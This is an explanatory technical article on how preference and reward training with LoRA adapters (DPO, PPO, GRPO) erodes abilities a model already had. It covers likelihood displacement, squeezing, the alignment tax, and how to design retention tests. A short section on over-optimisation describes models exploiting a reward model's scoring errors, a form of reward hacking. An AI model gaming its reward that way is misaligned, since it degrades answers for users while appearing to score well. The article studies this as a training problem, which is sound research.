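# Catastrophic forgetting when LoRA adapters are trained on preferences or rewards

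## What is trained, and what can be lost

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of something a neural network has already learned when it is trained on something new. Language models show a milder form late in their training. For example, a developer might take a model that already writes code, translates French and answers in a required format, train it a little further so that people prefer its answers, and then find that it has lost some of its ability to translate or follow the format. Many developers do this final stage of training with a LoRA adapter, a small set of new weights added alongside the old ones, because it needs far less memory than retraining the whole model. The old weights stay frozen, but the model can still lose abilities.

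### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and gives the model most of its abilities. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, and in doing so picks up facts, grammar, several languages and some ability to reason. It does not pick up the habit of doing what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, gives an example from the pretrained model GPT-3. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more writing assignments.

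Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to answer prompts. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and training makes the model more likely to reproduce them. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this. SFT can also teach a good deal of specialised skill. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes a mathematics model whose SFT stage used 776,000 worked problems.

The next stage, preference or reward training, uses comparisons or scores because people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an expert one (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). For InstructGPT, OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict these rankings, then trained the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly. This stage mostly improves the model's choice among answers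 it could already give. Even so, raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3 with 175 billion.

All this later training takes far less computation than pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues report that pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, while their largest model took 4.9 for SFT and 60 for the reward stage. The starting model is the model just before preference or reward training, and forgetting is a fall in some ability that the starting model had.

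### What a LoRA adapter changes

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing the weights and training a small correction to them:

W' = W + (α/r)BA

W is one of the model's weight matrices, with d rows and k columns, and W' is the matrix the model uses in its place after training. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so their product BA has the same shape as W and can be added to it. The rank r limits how complex this correction can be, because every column of BA is a weighted sum of the same r columns of B. The constant α scales the correction.

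Full fine-tuning adjusts all 16,777,216 entries of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an ordinary size in a language model. At rank 16, LoRA's matrices A and B each have 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 entries, for a total of 131,072 trainable parameters, or one for every 128 in the full matrix.

Hu and colleagues initialize B to zero and A to random numbers, so BA is zero and training begins from exactly the starting model. After training, a developer can add the correction to W and store the sum, so the adapted model runs no slower than the original. For GPT-3, with rank 4 and adapters on only two kinds of matrix, the file of trained weights shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

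A model can lose abilities while an adapter is attached, even though W never changes, because its outputs depend on W', and corrections in dozens of layers can alter any answer it gives. Freezing W guarantees only that a developer who removes the adapter gets the starting model back intact. A small adapter does not necessarily have a small effect. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) reports that adapters matched full fine-tuning in reward optimisation on mathematics problems even at rank 1. The paper's explanation is that such training carries little information, roughly 320,000 bits in one of the experiments, while a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model already has 3 million parameters. The experiments did not measure forgetting, but an adapter with that much spare capacity could also change behaviour that the training did not target.

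### KL divergence

Preference and reward methods usually include some brake on how far the model may move, and the brake depends on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For distributions P and Q over the same answers,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) )

where the sum runs over all answers y. Suppose the starting model answers some question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and after training it answers "yes" 90% of the time. With natural logarithms, the divergence of the trained model from the starting model is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), which comes to 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368. Had nothing changed, it would be zero. The order matters: with the two models swapped, the same shift gives 0.511. A real model has far too many possible answers to sum over, so training code estimates the figure from sampled ones.

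### Reward optimisation: PPO and GRPO

The usual reward objective is to make this quantity as large as possible:

E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL( π_θ(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

Here x is a prompt from the training set, y is the model's answer, and r(x, y) is the score that answer receives (this r is not the rank). E is the average over prompts and answers. π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and θ is its trainable weights, which in a LoRA run are just the entries of A and B. π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy that is normally the starting model. The KL term also averages over the training prompts. The weight β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference. Ouyang and colleagues used β = 0.02, which would make the penalty for the shift from 50% to 90% in the example above about 0.007 units of reward.

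Rafailov and colleagues explain that this penalty keeps the model near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and keeps its answers varied. Protecting old skills was not its main purpose. It also measures change only on the training prompts, so if those are all in English, it does not directly penalize a collapse in the model's French.

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is the older of the two common ways to pursue the objective. The model writes answers and the reward model scores them. Another network, the value function, estimates the expected reward at each point, and the advantage is the reward minus this estimate. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. It also clips each update, so that changing a token's probability by more than a set fraction (20% in InstructGPT) brings no further gain. Clipping compares the model with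 a recent version of itself, and only the KL penalty compares it with the starting model. Many small updates can therefore still add up to a large change, even when each stays within the clipping limit.

*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which drops the value function. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, 64 of them in the original experiments, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of four are correct and a correct answer earns 1, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so correct answers get +1 and wrong ones −1. If all four are correct, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update. Dropping the value function saves memory because the trainer only has to hold the current model and the reference, according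 to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

Standard GRPO puts the KL penalty directly into the loss. However, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) allows the KL weight to be zero, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits the term. Knowing that a model was "trained with GRPO" is therefore not enough to tell whether training penalized it for moving away from the starting model.

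### Preference optimisation: DPO

DPO (direct preference optimisation) needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh answers during training. It works from a fixed file of prompts, each with a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, and minimises this loss:

−E[ log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ]

The fraction with y_w is the chosen answer's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the reference model. The fraction with y_l is the same ratio for the rejected answer. σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and E is now the average over the file. When training begins from the reference model, both fractions equal 1, their logarithms are zero, and the loss on every pair is −log 0.5, or 0.693. The loss falls as the first fraction grows relative to the second. Each update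 pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, most strongly on pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order.

Rafailov and colleagues derived the loss from the reward objective. In theory, the best model under that objective gives each answer the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(r(x, y)/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives β times the log of the ratio of the best model's probability to the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. They then assumed the Bradley–Terry model of human choice, in which the chance that someone prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the answers' rewards. The prompt term cancels, leaving the DPO loss. β therefore plays a similar part in both methods, but DPO never computes a KL divergence and compares the trained model with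 the reference model only on the answers in the file.

### Catastrophic forgetting

The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen drew attention to the problem in 1989 with an experiment that French (1999) describes in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. They trained a small network on the 17 addition facts that involve a one (1 + 1 up to 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 up to 1 + 9) until it answered them all correctly, and then on the 17 that involve a two. Within one to five rounds of training on the new sums, accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by round 15 it was zero. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget the first, but more gradually.

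These networks forget because they store everything in one set of shared weights. Sharing weights lets a network generalise, but it also means that new learning changes the weights that old learning depends on. French also notes that some networks that seemed to have forgotten everything relearned the old material very quickly, so part of the knowledge must have survived. This matters for repair, although later work found that not all forgetting is so easily reversed.

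French also describes work in which networks first trained on a broad sample of a regular domain stopped showing catastrophic interference. Pretraining on text looks rather like that, but it has not eliminated forgetting in language models. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), a review, still finds that deep networks almost completely lack the human ability to keep learning without losing old skills. The losses in aligned language models tend to be partial, though, so "catastrophic" is often too strong a word.

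### The alignment tax

"Alignment tax" now usually means the forgetting of general abilities caused by alignment training, but the term was originally broader. Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* traces it to an August 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* includes extra developer time and computation as well as lost performance. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) tested whether a prompt meant to make models helpful, honest and harmless caused a tax without preference training. With the prompt, smaller models wrote worse Python code and larger ones wrote better code.

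InstructGPT made the tax widely known as a cost of reward training. Ouyang and colleagues trained all the weights, with PPO, and found that scores on several public tests fell. These are the results for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few worked examples in each prompt:

| Test | GPT-3 | After SFT | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 |
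| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 |
| DROP, reasoning over a passage (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 |
| QuAC, questions in a dialogue (F1) | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 |
| HellaSwag, common sense (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 |

The translation score fell by a third. The HellaSwag loss, by contrast, appears at the SFT stage. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, both later models beat GPT-3. The drop from the second column to the third is only a rough guide to the effect of PPO, because the PPO run started from a different SFT model than the one in the table. The starting model was trained for 2 passes over the data instead of 16, with some pretraining text mixed in. Mixing pretraining text into the PPO stage as well recovered most of the loss.

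### Which stage the model has lost

On QuAC, the score rose with SFT but fell below GPT-3's after PPO, so the PPO model lost both the gain from SFT and some of the ability it had from pretraining. A model can also lose only one of the two. It may still translate well but no longer return its answers in the format that SFT taught it, or it may keep the format but translate badly.

The term "alignment tax" is used both for losing abilities from pretraining and for losing abilities learned in SFT. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, define it as forgetting pretrained abilities, though they measure it against the model after SFT. They trained all the weights of a 3-billion-parameter model on whichever of its own answers a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept falling, while common-sense scores first improved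 and then dropped. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) also uses the term, but tests whether PPO models still follow instructions on unfamiliar tasks as well as their SFT baseline did. The loss depended on the reward design, and removing components from the paper's own reward made it worse.

This distinction determines which tests to run and which data could help. A team that did its own SFT still has the SFT examples, but it seldom has the pretraining data, which developers often do not publish, as Lin and colleagues note. The effect of preference training also depends on where the SFT learning is stored. If the team merged an earlier SFT adapter into W, preference training leaves those weights frozen and can only add to them, but if the team keeps training the same adapter, preference training overwrites the SFT learning directly.

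Before training, the team has to pick the abilities the model must keep, choose tests for them, and decide how large a fall in performance it will accept. It then chooses between preference and reward optimisation and decides how close the model must stay to its starting point. Next, it sets the adapter's rank and chooses which layers the adapter covers, then sets the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, and then decides whether to mix in general-purpose examples and how many. During training, the team has to decide how often to test and what result should stop the run. If the model still loses an ability, the team must choose between repairing the model and going back to an earlier version.

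## How preference or reward training overwrites earlier learning

During preference or reward training, ordinary updates can damage an old ability, such as translation, even when the code is correct and the data is clean.

### One update

Training proceeds in small steps. At each step the software computes the loss on a batch of examples, then the gradient, which gives, for every trainable weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. It then moves all the weights a short distance in the opposite direction:

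Δθ = −η ∇L_new

Here θ is the trainable weights, η is the learning rate and L_new is the loss on the preference or reward data. Let L_old be the model's loss on something it learned earlier, such as translation. For a small step, that loss changes by about

ΔL_old ≈ ∇L_old · Δθ = −η ( ∇L_old · ∇L_new )

The dot product multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. If it is positive, the two tasks require similar changes to the weights, and translation improves as the model learns the preferences. If it is negative, translation gets worse. The update rule doesn't include L_old, so the software takes the same step in both cases. While the model was still training on translation examples, a step that harmed translation produced errors that later gradients corrected. Preference data contains no translation examples, so training no longer corrects these errors.

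The approximation leaves out a term that grows with the square of the step's length. Steele (2026) keeps this term in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*. The term implies that a long step can harm an old ability even when the dot product is zero.

The same reasoning applies to single examples. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split the effect of one training step on the model's prediction for another input into three factors: the model's current prediction for that input, the similarity of the model's gradients for the two inputs, and the error on the training example. In their example, a small network learns to read handwritten digits. A step on an image of a 4 also raises the probability of "4" for images of a 9, which the network treats as similar, and barely changes its predictions for dissimilar images.

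### Why freezing W does not prevent it

For an input x, the adapted layer computes

W'x = Wx + (α/r)BAx

A LoRA layer outputs Wx + BAx, where W is the frozen pretrained weight matrix and B and A are the trained adapter matrices. Freezing W keeps Wx the same for a given x, but the layer adds BAx for every input, whether x comes from a preference prompt or a request to translate French. It has no mechanism for turning the adapter off on old tasks.

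A rank-1 adapter shows how the change spreads to other inputs. B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so, leaving out the scaling, the adapter adds b(a·x) to the layer's output for an input x. The number a·x measures how far x points along a, and b is the direction in which the output moves. Suppose training on preference prompts has made a equal to u, a typical preference input of length 1. Then a·u = 1, and the output for u moves by b. If an input v from a translation request also has length 1, and u·v = 0.3, its output moves by 0.3b, or 30% as far, even though the training data contained no translation requests. The output for an input at right angles to u does not change.

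Whether 30% does harm depends on how close the old decision was. Suppose the layer feeds directly into the logits, the scores that the model turns into probabilities, and b raises the score of a chatty opening by 4 points relative to a plain one. On the translation request, the chatty opening then gains 30% of that, or 1.2 points. If the plain translation used to lead by 3 points, it still scores higher, but if it led by 1, the model now opens with small talk. A smooth change in the weights can therefore flip some answers but not others.

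In a real adapter, A starts out random and B starts at zero, so the first step changes only B, and the overlap between Au and Av determines how much that step affects v. On average, v still gets 30% of the change. But for a single random A, the share varies with a spread of about 0.95/√r, or 0.24 at rank 16, so even unrelated inputs can affect each other early in training.

Inputs to a language model usually have a lot in common, such as the chat format, the language and the general shape of a request. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) use a small mathematical model in which every input is the sum of a shared part and an individual part. The individual parts hardly overlap, so the shared part dominates, and training on new facts pushes the internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction.

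Overlap determines how much the model's output on an old input changes, but the change can help when heavily overlapping tasks need the same correction. Steele's experiments suggest that forgetting can't be inferred from geometry alone. He trained adapters on sequences of supervised tasks. In the synthetic tasks, forgetting rose as the tasks' gradients became less aligned, the opposite of what the rank-1 example suggests. In the image tasks, the simple correlation was reversed, with more forgetting when gradients were more aligned, which he attributes to differences in task difficulty.

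Freezing W may still reduce forgetting compared with full fine-tuning. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on encoder models that learn one task after another. LoRA reduced forgetting but did not eliminate it, and the paper gives the frozen weights as the best-supported reason for the reduction. The experiments did not involve preference or reward training.

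### The DPO loss depends only on a margin

Only the margin enters the DPO loss: the change in the chosen answer's log-probability since the reference model, minus the change in the rejected answer's. Take β = 0.1 and suppose that training lowers the chosen answer's log-probability by 5 and the rejected answer's by 25. The margin is −5 − (−25) = 20, and the loss is

−log σ(0.1 × 20) = −log 0.881 = 0.127

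Suppose DPO training with β = 0.1 lowers the log-probability of the chosen answer by 5 and that of the rejected answer by 25. The loss falls from 0.693 to 0.127, which looks like a success on the training chart, even though the chosen answer has become e⁵, or about 148, times less likely. The loss would also be 0.127 if the chosen answer had kept its probability and the rejected answer's log-probability had fallen by 20. An SFT loss on the chosen answer would have risen by 5.

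The gradient shows how both answers can fall. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) writes the update direction as c(g⁺ − g⁻), where g⁺ and g⁻ are the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities and c is a positive number that shrinks as the margin grows. A step in that direction changes the chosen answer's log-probability in proportion to

g⁺·g⁺ − g⁺·g⁻

The first term is the direct increase in the chosen answer's log-probability, and the second is the side effect of lowering the rejected answer's. Suppose g⁺ has length 1, g⁻ has length 3 and the cosine between them is 0.5. Then g⁺·g⁻ = 1.5, so the chosen answer's log-probability changes by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 units and the rejected answer's by 1.5 − 9 = −7.5. The margin grows by 7 units, so the loss falls even though the chosen answer becomes less likely.

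### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect, in which the average log-probability of the chosen answers falls along with the preference loss, likelihood displacement. It is common, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report it. It can be harmless, since the lost probability may go to answers that are just as good. Razin and colleagues investigated where that probability goes. They appear to have trained all the weights, since their training details mention no adapter.

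Their simplest experiment used one-word answers to a single prompt, which asked the model whether it would make a given statement. After a short SFT stage, they ran 100 steps of DPO with β = 0.1. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its worst, but most of it went to harmless variants such as "yes". When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" briefly gained. After five steps "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average, but by step 25 nearly all the probability had moved to variants of "no".

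Earlier papers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, to many training examples or long answers, or to the SFT stage. But displacement occurs even when training on one prompt with one-word answers, so it doesn't require many examples or long answers. It also appeared when Razin and colleagues skipped SFT.

They trace it to the geometry of the model's last layer, which holds a vector for each token and scores the token by the dot product of that vector with the model's internal state. DPO moves the internal state along the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The two words mean nearly the same thing, so the subtraction removes most of what their vectors share, including the negative meaning. In Gemma-2B, the part of the difference that pointed along "No" had length 0.16, and the part at right angles to it had length 3.14. The step therefore barely moved the state toward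 "No", and it raised the score of any token whose vector pointed along the rest of the difference, whatever that token meant.

Using a LoRA adapter does not obviously prevent preference training from making the chosen answer less likely. Razin and colleagues prove that this cannot happen with one prompt and one-word answers if training changes only the token vectors and leaves the internal state fixed. LoRA usually freezes the token vectors and changes the layers that produce the internal state, so the proof usually does not apply to it.

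For longer answers they derived a score that predicts which pairs cause trouble, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES). Let H⁺ be the sum of the model's internal states over the tokens of the chosen answer, and H⁻ the same for the rejected answer. Then

CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − H⁺·H⁺

CHES makes the same comparison as the gradient example above, with internal states in place of gradients, and a high score predicts a fall in the chosen answer's probability. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in two public preference datasets by CHES and ran DPO separately on groups of 512 from different points in the ranking. On UltraFeedback, one of the two datasets, the probability of the chosen answers fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits separating the two answers, a measure suggested in an earlier paper, predicted almost nothing. High-scoring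 pairs often had a rejected answer longer than the chosen one, because the internal states of different answers nearly always have a positive dot product (over 99% of the time in Llama-3-8B), so a longer rejected answer adds more positive terms to H⁺·H⁻.

In the most worrying experiment, researchers tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. For each request, they sampled two answers from the model itself and marked a refusal as better than compliance. The models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of pairs both answers were refusals, and a separate reward model chose the better one. One pass of DPO, roughly a dozen updates on about 370 pairs in batches of 32, weakened the existing behavior it was meant to strengthen. The refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar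 drops on held-out requests. The learning rate was the highest that kept training stable, 50 times the rate in the other experiments, so a lower rate might reduce the loss.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the loss and raised refusal rates. The log-probability of the chosen refusals still fell, by 45.7 for Gemma and 27.7 for Llama. A drop in the log-probability of chosen answers is therefore a reason to check what the model now writes, not proof of harm.

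Displacement is especially likely to hurt when few answers are correct, because probability taken from a correct answer, such as a valid proof, will probably go to a wrong one. Probability taken from a polite reply can go to another polite reply. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes this connection and cites four earlier papers that found DPO tends to weaken mathematics and reasoning.

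### Pushing an unlikely answer down

Ren and Sutherland describe a related mechanism, the squeezing effect. Suppose a model gives four possible next tokens probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and one training step lowers the last one. The update reduces that token's score and raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability. With a step of size 1 applied directly to the scores, the probabilities become 80%, 14%, 6% and 0.2%. The most likely token gains ten percentage points, while the second and third tokens become less likely even though the training data gave no reason to lower them.

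In DPO, the upward push on the chosen answer cancels this effect wherever the two answers share the same preceding text. Once they diverge, only the downward push acts on the rejected answer's later tokens, because their context is no longer shared. Over many steps, more and more probability can collect on tokens that were already likely. Ren and Sutherland suggest this as a reason why models sometimes repeat the same phrases after long DPO runs.

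The squeeze is strongest when the rejected answer was already unlikely, which is typical of a fixed preference dataset whose answers came from people or other models. This is one reason to use on-policy data, but it is not always enough, since the refusal experiment sampled both answers from the starting model and still ran into trouble. Squeezing depends on how unlikely the rejected answer is, while CHES measures how similar the two answers are in the model's internal states, so a dataset can have unlikely rejected answers, overly similar pairs, or both.

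### What the tie to the reference model leaves open

The constraint from the reference model covers only the training prompts, and in DPO it is weaker than it looks. The reference model affects only c, the strength of the push from each pair, and not the direction of the push. With β = 0.1, c starts at 0.05 and falls to 0.012 when the margin reaches 20. The push weakens but never reverses to restore the probability of a chosen answer that has become too unlikely.

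The KL penalty in reward optimisation pulls the model back towards its starting behaviour. It has no effect on the first step, because the divergence is then at its minimum, where its slope is zero, but it grows stronger as answers to the training prompts drift. It also helps preserve other abilities indirectly, since a smaller b in the rank-1 example means a smaller 0.3b. However, the penalty doesn't measure the 0.3b, so if a step gains more reward on the training prompts than it adds in penalty there, training still takes it, regardless of the effect on translation.

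LoRA can also change outputs in ways that a penalty computed on the training prompts cannot detect. The gradient for A is always a combination of training inputs, so plain gradient descent leaves A's random starting values unchanged in every direction orthogonal to those inputs. Once B is no longer zero, an old input orthogonal to the training inputs can still pass through those random values and change the output.

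Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* that KL regularisation cannot prevent forgetting when the SFT data and the preference data differ. They also prove that training on the two in sequence can be suboptimal. They analyse DPO followed by SFT, but the argument about the data applies in either order.

### Over-optimising an imperfect reward

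Optimising against a reward model can turn a small scoring error into a nearly fixed habit. Suppose two answers to a prompt are equally good and equally likely under the reference model, but the reward model scores the longer one 0.1 higher. The derivation of DPO showed that the optimal model under the KL-penalised objective weights each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, the longer answer gets 73% of the two answers' combined probability. With β = 0.02, the value used for InstructGPT, it gets 99.3%, and with no penalty it gets 100%.

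Real runs stop well short of this optimum but move towards it, so the damage tends to grow with the length of the run. At first the model mostly drops answers that really are bad. Later, more of the remaining differences in score come from the reward model's mistakes, and the model also writes answers unlike those the reward model scored accurately. The habit of writing long, confident answers then spreads by overlap to prompts outside the training set, where such answers may be wrong. Scores can easily fall on a reading-comprehension test that expects a short phrase, for example.

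Reward training can narrow the range of answers a model gives even when the reward is exactly right. For example, a model might solve a mathematics problem by a common method 60% of the time, solve it by a rarer, equally valid method 10% of the time, and get it wrong the other 30%. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the average reward is 0.7. In the simplest form of reward optimisation, each option's score changes in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. The common method's score rises by 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, the rare one's rises by 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, and the wrong answer's falls by 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. After a step of size 1, the probabilities are 67.5%, 9.7% and 22.8%. The rare method became slightly less likely, even though it was always correct, because the model used it less often than the common one. Over thousands of steps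 it could nearly disappear, and the model would then fail on problems that only the rare method solves.

PPO and GRPO both push down the probability of answers with a negative advantage, so squeezing can occur with them too. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the single-update analysis to GRPO, where the strength of the push varies from token to token. It proposes a score for spotting harmful tokens before the update.

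### Erased, or no longer used

A model whose test score drops may have lost the ability being tested, or it may still have the ability but no longer use it when given the test's prompts. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) argue for the second explanation in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*. They propose that a model implicitly infers which task a prompt calls for and then performs that task. In their account, fine-tuning skews this inference towards the tasks in the new data but leaves the old abilities in place, so a different prompt can bring them back.

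Preference training could almost halve a model's translation score without making it worse at translating. Suppose, for example, that both before and after training, a model translates correctly 90% of the time when it treats a prompt as a translation request. Before training, it treats 95% of the test prompts this way and scores 85.5%. After training, it responds to half of the prompts by chatting about the French text instead of translating it, and its score falls to 45%.

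*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in a comparison of almost 30 models with their earlier versions. Some of the models had been pretrained further on code. When asked who was president of the United States, such a model might answer and then continue into code, sometimes with the answer inside the code, which made it hard for the grading software to find. Including a few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem. Harmon and colleagues warn that even their own measure of forgetting, which corrects for lucky guesses, may count abilities as forgotten when a model still has them but does not show them.

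The clearest evidence that forgotten knowledge can survive comes from Palit and colleagues, who used supervised training on text, without adapters, preferences or rewards. They taught a small language model facts about invented people, then trained it only on facts about new people, whose home towns and employers came from a different set of possible answers. Recall of the old facts collapsed. As the model learned the new facts, much of the old recall returned, although the old facts never reappeared in training, and then it slowly declined. The collapse came from a single shift that moved all the old facts' representations together and favoured the new set of answers. Subtracting the shift removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. The researchers attribute this decline to changes specific to each fact, which do destroy what the model had stored.

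The researchers repeated the test on OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model. Recall of previously learned facts collapsed again. It recovered when the new facts concerned invented people with randomly assigned details, but never recovered by itself when they concerned real products and their makers. In both cases, removing the largest rank-1 component from the change in each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect. A rank-1 adapter has the same form as the removed component, so even the smallest adapter could in principle hide a great deal of knowledge. However, the test covered only one small model, and it does not show that preference training causes the same pattern of damage.

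To tell the two explanations apart, a team can start by rewording the test to state the task explicitly, include a few worked examples, or use another language. If the score recovers and the new prompt doesn't give away the answers, the model still had the ability. If the score doesn't recover, the result is less informative, because another prompt might have worked.

Retraining gives stronger evidence when the team tests the model on material it wasn't retrained on. Suppose the team retrains the model briefly on 50 forgotten facts and then asks about 500 others. If those return too, the retraining cannot have taught them, so the model must have kept them. The evidence is weaker for a general skill like translation, because 50 examples might teach some of the skill afresh. To account for this, the team can compare how quickly the model regains the skill with how quickly a similar model that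 never had it learns it from the same examples. Removing the adapter doesn't show whether it had hidden the ability or made it unusable, because the ability comes back in either case.

Whether a model has lost the underlying knowledge or only the ability to apply it to a task affects the choice of remedy. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) attributes the losses it studies to the ability to apply knowledge, and Palit and colleagues cite it for the finding that brief training on a few old examples can undo such losses. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) holds that retraining only the output layers can be enough. A better prompt may also restore performance without any training. If the knowledge itself is gone, a few examples will restore only what they contain, and the team needs either a broad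 sample of the old data or an earlier version of the model. Training for longer is unlikely to reverse the loss, since OLMo's recall of old facts kept declining in the product experiment even after the model had learned every new one.

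## Choosing the tests before training starts

A team will notice that a model has become worse at translating French only if it tests for that, because neither the preference loss nor the reward measures it. Before training, the team should choose a target test, which measures what the training should improve, and several retention tests, which measure abilities that the training should leave unchanged. Choosing early also keeps the team from picking tests afterwards because the new model does well on them.

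### The target test

Even a team that only worries about forgetting needs to test the skill being trained, because a model may forget little simply because training barely changed it. Harmon and colleagues tested INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained further by reward optimisation. After a correction for guessing, only 1.3% of its answers had gone from right to wrong. But the model had also barely improved on the mathematics tests that the training targeted, so Harmon and colleagues suspect that it had hardly changed.

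The target test has to measure what the preference pairs reward, and a test on the same subject may not. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained models with DPO on a mixture that included answers to patients' questions, ranked for correctness, clarity, empathy and safety. On new questions of the same kind, a language model acting as a blind judge preferred the trained Llama 70B's answers to the starting model's 81% of the time. But the trained model's score fell by 45% on a test of whether a biomedical passage describes a cause or only a correlation. After SFT, the score on that test rose by 34%, but the judge preferred the trained model's answers only 37% of the time. For the DPO run, the patients' questions make a good target test, and the biomedical passages belong among the retention tests.

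Answer length can distort the results of a target test. In *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, Yang, Jia and colleagues (2025) trained all the weights of Mistral 7B with DPO, and the model's average answer on the AlpacaEval 2 chat test became 70% longer. Judge models tend to favour longer answers, so part of a higher win rate may reflect length alone. A team can use a win rate that corrects for length, or at least report the average length beside it. It should also show the judge each pair of answers in both orders, since some judges favour whichever comes first.

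If a run optimises against a reward model, its target test needs a different judge, because the trained model may have learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. If a checker gives the reward, as in mathematics, held-out problems are enough.

### Testing the starting model first

Without scores from just before preference training, a team cannot tell whether that stage or an earlier one lowered accuracy. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on eight question-answering datasets, then gave it ordinary SFT on chat data, and then applied preference optimisation. They compared the final models with the model from before the chat SFT. Average accuracy on the eight datasets fell from 85.0% before the chat SFT to 83.8% after DPO, but either stage could have caused the drop.

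*EHR-RobustGym* (2026), a benchmark for clinical agents, has a better arrangement. It uses the same eight sets of questions, 10,072 in all, to test each original model, the model after 250 SFT updates, and the model after 250 further updates of DPO or PPO. The measurement after SFT can show losses that a comparison with the original model would hide. If a model scores 60% originally, 70% after SFT and 65% after DPO, it is 5 points better than the original but 5 points worse than when preference training began. If SFT was trained into a separate adapter, the team must attach that adapter when it tests the model that preference training starts from.

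The first round of testing also weeds out tests that have no room to fall. Suppose a model knows the answers to some multiple-choice questions and guesses the rest at random. If each question has k options and the model scores a, then Harmon and colleagues estimate the share it really knows as

(ka − 1) / (k − 1)

Random guessing scores 25% on a test with four options per question. A score of 80% therefore means the model can answer about 73% of the questions without guessing, and a score of 28% means it can answer 4%. If the model scoring 28% could no longer answer any of those, its score would drop by only three points, so the test would be nearly useless for measuring retention, however important its subject.

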